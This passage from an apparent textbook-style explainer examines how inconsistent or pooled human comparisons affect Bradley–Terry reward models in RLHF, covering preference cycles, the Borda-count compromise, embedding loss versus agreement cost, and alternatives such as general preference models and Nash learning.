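A learner who follows the Boltzmann model keeps making less preferred choices, which provide the missing evidence. If the learner eventually chooses thrillers 70 percent of the time, comedies 20 percent and documentaries 10 percent, the analyst can calculate, with *β* set to 1, that the reward for thrillers is about 1.25 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies about 0.69 higher than for documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting choices this way recovers the rewards with an average error that shrinks over time, even though the early choices reflect mistaken beliefs. But the analyst has to assume that the learner chooses comedies less often only because they like them less. If the learner chose comedies only on Sunday evenings with the family, the analyst would still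 calculate a difference of 1.25, even if the family's presence was the reason for those choices.

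## What does inconsistency do to reward models trained on comparisons?

A reward model gives every response a single score, even when the comparisons it was trained on are inconsistent. In the usual training data, inconsistency can't show up because each response appears in only one comparison. Pooling comparisons from people who disagree can create preference cycles that none of them would produce alone.

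Developers use reward models to train chatbots through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to predict these picks by scoring responses, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that get high scores. Errors in the scores therefore affect what the chatbot does.

### More than a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns scores into probabilities. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

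P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, training looks for the scores that minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

−ln P(preferred response over rejected response).

Suppose A scores 2 points more than B, which gives A an 88 percent chance of being picked. The comparison adds 0.13 to the total if the annotator picked A and 2.13 if they picked B. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the chances nor the total, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

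The gaps between scores have to add up, which is a much stronger condition than having a ranking. If A beats B 90 percent of the time, odds of 9 to 1, and B beats C just as often, then the odds of A beating C must be 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent. But a person who always ranks A above B above C, and slips on one comparison in ten whichever pair it is, picks A over C only 90 percent of the time. With equal amounts of data on the three pairs, the best-fitting scores predict 84 percent for A over B, 84 percent for B over C and 96 percent for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, even though the person's ranking never changes.

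The 98.8 percent figure also depends on an assumption about annotators' errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows if each response has a fixed value, annotators misjudge it by random amounts, and the differences between these errors follow a logistic distribution. If they followed a normal distribution instead, A would have to beat C 99.5 percent of the time.

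Sun and colleagues argue that such details often don't matter, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick out the best one. The reward model in the example does this, but RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between scores. The chatbot is usually trained to maximize its score minus a penalty, *β*, for straying from its original behaviour. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that under this training, a gap of *d* between the scores of A and B multiplies the chatbot's original odds of producing A instead of B by exp(*d*/*β*). With a *β* of 1, a gap of 2 multiplies those odds by 7.4 and a gap of 4 multiplies them by 55.

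### Why the training data can't reveal violations

A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and annotators have to compare all three pairs. If each prompt has only two responses and one comparison, scoring every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0 fits the whole dataset, even if the annotators flipped coins. A transitivity test on such data therefore has a pass rate of 100 percent, but its power and predictive success are both zero, as with a GARP test on a single purchase.

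This structure seems to be common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the usual format as a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

Sun and colleagues likewise describe each response as compared only once, which gives *N*/2 comparisons for *N* responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of a given pair of responses. Individual datasets can differ from this common practice. Some contain rankings of several responses, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but a ranking can't contain a cycle either.

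Asking each question once also records only what the annotator thought that day, so the dataset doesn't show which answers are unstable, such as the moral judgments that people reverse a week later.

A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it relies on traits that responses to different prompts share. As a result, choices made on different prompts can conflict. Suppose annotators pick a friendly response over an accurate one on the first prompt, an accurate one over a short one on the second, and a short one over a friendly one on the third. No model that gives each trait a fixed value can fit all three picks. A model could fit them by letting the value of each trait depend on the prompt, and perhaps it should, since people may want different things from a medical answer and a joke.

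Votes on whole chatbots do provide enough comparisons for a test. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare responses from two language models and vote for one. Sun and colleagues cite a study with 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, over 26,000 per model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cyclic patterns in a smaller public release, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. Even votes that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly would show some cyclic patterns by chance, so the paper simulated 2,000 sets of such votes for comparison. After an adjustment for sampling noise, the real votes departed from the model by about 0.0013 bits per comparison. For evenly matched chatbots, that is an error of about 2 percentage points in the probability of winning.

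The Bradley–Terry model therefore describes these contests well. But the votes come from many voters and cover many prompts, so averaging over them could hide contradictions about particular responses.

### Cycles from consistent people

Suppose Ann ranks three responses A > B > C, Ben ranks them B > C > A, and Cleo ranks them C > A > B. As with the adviser's rankings of meeting places on three different days, each ranking is consistent, but pooling them creates a cycle in which two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. When the rankings belong to different people, this is called *Condorcet's paradox*, after the eighteenth-century philosopher who described it.

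Such cycles need a particular mix of opinions. If three people ranked three responses at random, the majority's preferences would form a cycle only one time in 18. Pooling can also hide cycles, because cycles in opposite directions cancel out.

If each annotator answers only one question, pooled votes can't show whether a cycle comes from disagreement or from individuals who contradict themselves. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types of annotator in a group requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise comparisons. The same problem arises when language models supply the labels. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent incoherence may come from pooling several coherent orderings.

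Choices pooled from different annotators can violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose half of the annotators follow the model exactly, with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half pick at random. Together they choose A over B 69 percent of the time, B over C 69 percent of the time, and A over C 74 percent of the time. If the pooled choices followed the model, the first two figures would put the third at 83 percent.

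When annotators disagree, fitting one score to each option means choosing a compromise between their preferences. Rawat calls this a hidden rule for combining them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that the rule amounts to the *Borda count*, which ranks each option by its average share of votes against the others.

This rule can go against the majority. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 percent to 40, but all five annotators prefer B to C. On average, B wins 70 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent, so if the dataset covers all pairs equally, the reward model scores B highest. Without C in the data, it would score A highest, even though the Bradley–Terry model assumes that other options don't affect the odds between A and B.

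### What a more detailed model can see

A reward model usually has an encoder, which turns each response into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a small final part, which turns the embedding into a score. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues study how this constraint affects the model's fit when annotators disagree.

In their example, response A has only the first of two features, response B has only the second, and response C has both. Two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

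If the embedding contains only the first feature, the model can't distinguish the first and third responses, so it has to predict an even split between them, although two-thirds of annotators prefer the third. If the embedding contains both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but it still can't fit the votes. Each two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps add up to 2.08, but score gaps around a cycle must add up to zero.

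Dong and colleagues prove that this split applies in general:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The excess loss is how much worse the model predicts than someone who knew the true share of votes for every pair. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same. The *agreement cost* comes from scores that don't match the votes the model can distinguish using the embedding.

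In the example, the model does best with either embedding by giving all three responses the same score. The excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but it is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two. Adding the second feature doesn't change the predictions, but it shows that the excess loss comes from the votes rather than the embedding.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on three datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). In all three, more detailed embeddings had a lower embedding loss but a higher agreement cost. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

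If a more detailed embedding keeps everything the simpler one contained, the final part of the model can ignore the additions and reproduce the old scores. With perfect fitting and no restriction on the scores, adding detail could therefore never raise the total. The optimum at an intermediate level of detail must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting.

The Jester and Sushi results also don't measure individual inconsistency, because the researchers derived each person's comparisons from that person's own ratings or ranking, which can't produce a cycle. Any cycles in the pooled data come from disagreement between people, and the example with indifferent annotators shows that agreement can be lost even without cycles.

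The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but the chatbot's probabilities still imply a score for each response. Dong and colleagues show that the same split applies to those scores.

### Do the scores show how much people care?

The Bradley–Terry model infers how strong a preference is from how often people choose one option over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency can be a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would assign both improvements about the same score gap.

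This matters when a developer has to choose between chatbots. Suppose one chatbot is better by 0.2 units of value on each of two prompts, and another is better by 100 units on a third. The first wins more comparisons, even though the second is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always find the most preferred chatbot.

To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 answers. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic curve would predict, with fewer extreme values. This is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, although Whitfill and Slocum count it as evidence. The model assumes logistic noise when people compare a given pair, but the amounts reflect both noise and differences in the true gaps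 from one pair to another, which the model doesn't restrict.

They also trained one model on the amounts and another on ordinary comparisons, then used both to predict amounts that neither had seen. The model trained on amounts had a 56 percent lower mean squared error. We would expect some advantage, since only that model had trained on the kind of answer it had to predict, but the advantage should have been small if comparisons already captured how strong people's preferences were. The annotators never paid, so the amounts may not accurately measure what they value either.

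A defender of the model can reply that it was never meant to be a theory of value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation and "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". That is a reasonable defence of using the scores to predict choices, but it doesn't justify reading a score gap as a measure of how much something matters.

### Teaching people to fit the model

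Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

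People can sensibly compare paths in at least two ways. They can add up the points collected along each path, or they can judge which path shows better decisions, given where the vehicle could go next. The two methods can rank paths differently, just as buying a winning lottery ticket has a good result but may still have been a bad decision. Designers of a reward-learning algorithm have to assume that people use one of them.

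The researchers tried to steer people toward each method by showing them the relevant numbers, training them, or rewording the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | Method encouraged | People | Answers fit the method better? | Learned rewards better? |
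|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Points | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Decisions | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Points | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Decisions | 9 | No clear change | Yes |

The last column shows whether the inferred rewards led to near-optimal play more often than those inferred from a control group. Most of the groups were small, and the wording of a question can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third method significantly shifted answers toward the decision method instead.

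Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these interventions change how people express their preferences but not the underlying rewards. This is convincing in the game, because the rules fix the rewards and everyone learned them. Two people with the same aim could answer differently because they understood "prefer" differently, and a clearer question improves the measurement by removing that ambiguity.

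For moral questions, no rulebook defines the right rewards. Annotators could learn never to produce a cycle even if they had no ranking to report. They might stick to an arbitrary first answer, like the students who priced keyboards. The reward model would then fit their answers better, but because the training would have produced that improvement, it wouldn't be evidence that the model describes their values.

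Even in the game, people trained to compare points gave answers that fit the model more closely than the control group's, yet the rewards inferred from their answers led to good play less often. The researchers think these comparisons left too much about the rewards undetermined. They could detect the problem only because they knew the true rewards. A researcher who doesn't know them could at least ask people whether they endorse the answers they gave after training, or check whether the inferred rewards predict the judgments of untrained people.

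### Giving up the single score

If the comparisons really are cyclic, another option is to replace the single score with a *general preference model*, which predicts the probability that one response beats another and can represent cycles. The simplest kind takes both responses as input, so comparing every pair among ten responses requires 45 evaluations, whereas scoring each response separately requires ten.

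Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this cost by representing each response as an arrow instead of a number. In two dimensions, with arrows (*a*₁, *a*₂) for A and (*b*₁, *b*₂) for B, the log-odds of A beating B are

*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁.

The formula gives a positive number if B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows of length 0.89, each a third of a turn from the next, reproduce the circle of two-thirds majorities. If every arrow's second number is 1, the formula reduces to *a*₁ − *b*₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

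In the two-dimensional example, the arrows can't represent a response that everyone prefers to the three in the cycle. A fourth arrow would have to lie less than half a turn behind each of the other three, and no position does. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that more dimensions help but that no fixed number is enough for every possible cycle. The paper adds an ordinary score to the arrows, so that the log-odds have a ranking part and a cyclic part.

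A cyclic part doesn't imply that anyone's choices form a cycle. The person who makes a mistake on one comparison in ten has log-odds of 2.2 on each of the three pairs. With the pairs weighted equally, these log-odds split into score gaps of about 1.46 between neighbours and 2.93 between A and C, plus a cyclic part of 0.73. This person has a firm ranking, and the cyclic part comes entirely from how they make mistakes.

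Without a score, a developer needs another way to decide what the chatbot should say. *Nash learning*, which Huang and colleagues trace to Munos and colleagues, treats the choice as a game between two chatbots. It looks for a chatbot, *π*, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival, *π*′:

maximize over *π* the minimum over *π*′ of P(*π* beats *π*′).

In the circle of two-thirds majorities, Nash learning gives each response a third of the time. This mixture wins exactly half its comparisons against any single response. In the example with five annotators, Nash learning always gives A, which a majority prefers to each alternative, while the reward model scored B highest. Neither result is neutral, because Nash learning follows the majority even though two of the five annotators rank A last, while the reward model gives weight to B's unanimous win over C.

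Nash learning supports a weaker claim than a reward model does, namely that no rival would win more than half of the comparisons. It doesn't measure how good any response is or how much more people value one response than another. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly says that other methods that handle cycles "effectively abandon the reward modeling paradigm".

### Human cycles and constructed ones

Much of the evidence for these alternatives comes from cycles that researchers built. Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback on chatbot responses, using criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model predicted these comparisons with 100 percent accuracy, while a Bradley–Terry model was right between 50 and 63 percent of the time. This shows that their model can represent a cycle, but not that people's preferences contain one.

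The gains were smaller on RewardBench, a standard test in which a model identifies the better of two responses. Accuracy rose from 74.9 to 82.3 percent with a small language model and from 90.6 to 91.9 percent with a larger one. Since a single pair can't form a cycle, these gains don't show that cycles are common. The extra flexibility may have helped in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train chatbots, with another language model as the judge. After three rounds of training, the chatbots trained with the general preference model had the higher win rate in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But they also wrote longer responses. When the win rate was corrected for length, they did worse in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

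The experiments with gambles showed that people's choices sometimes form cycles, but researchers chose those gambles to provoke cycles. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences exhibit cycles, but they don't measure how often this happens with chatbot responses. To measure that, researchers would need the same person to compare all three pairs among three responses, then repeat each comparison later to help separate real cycles from slips.
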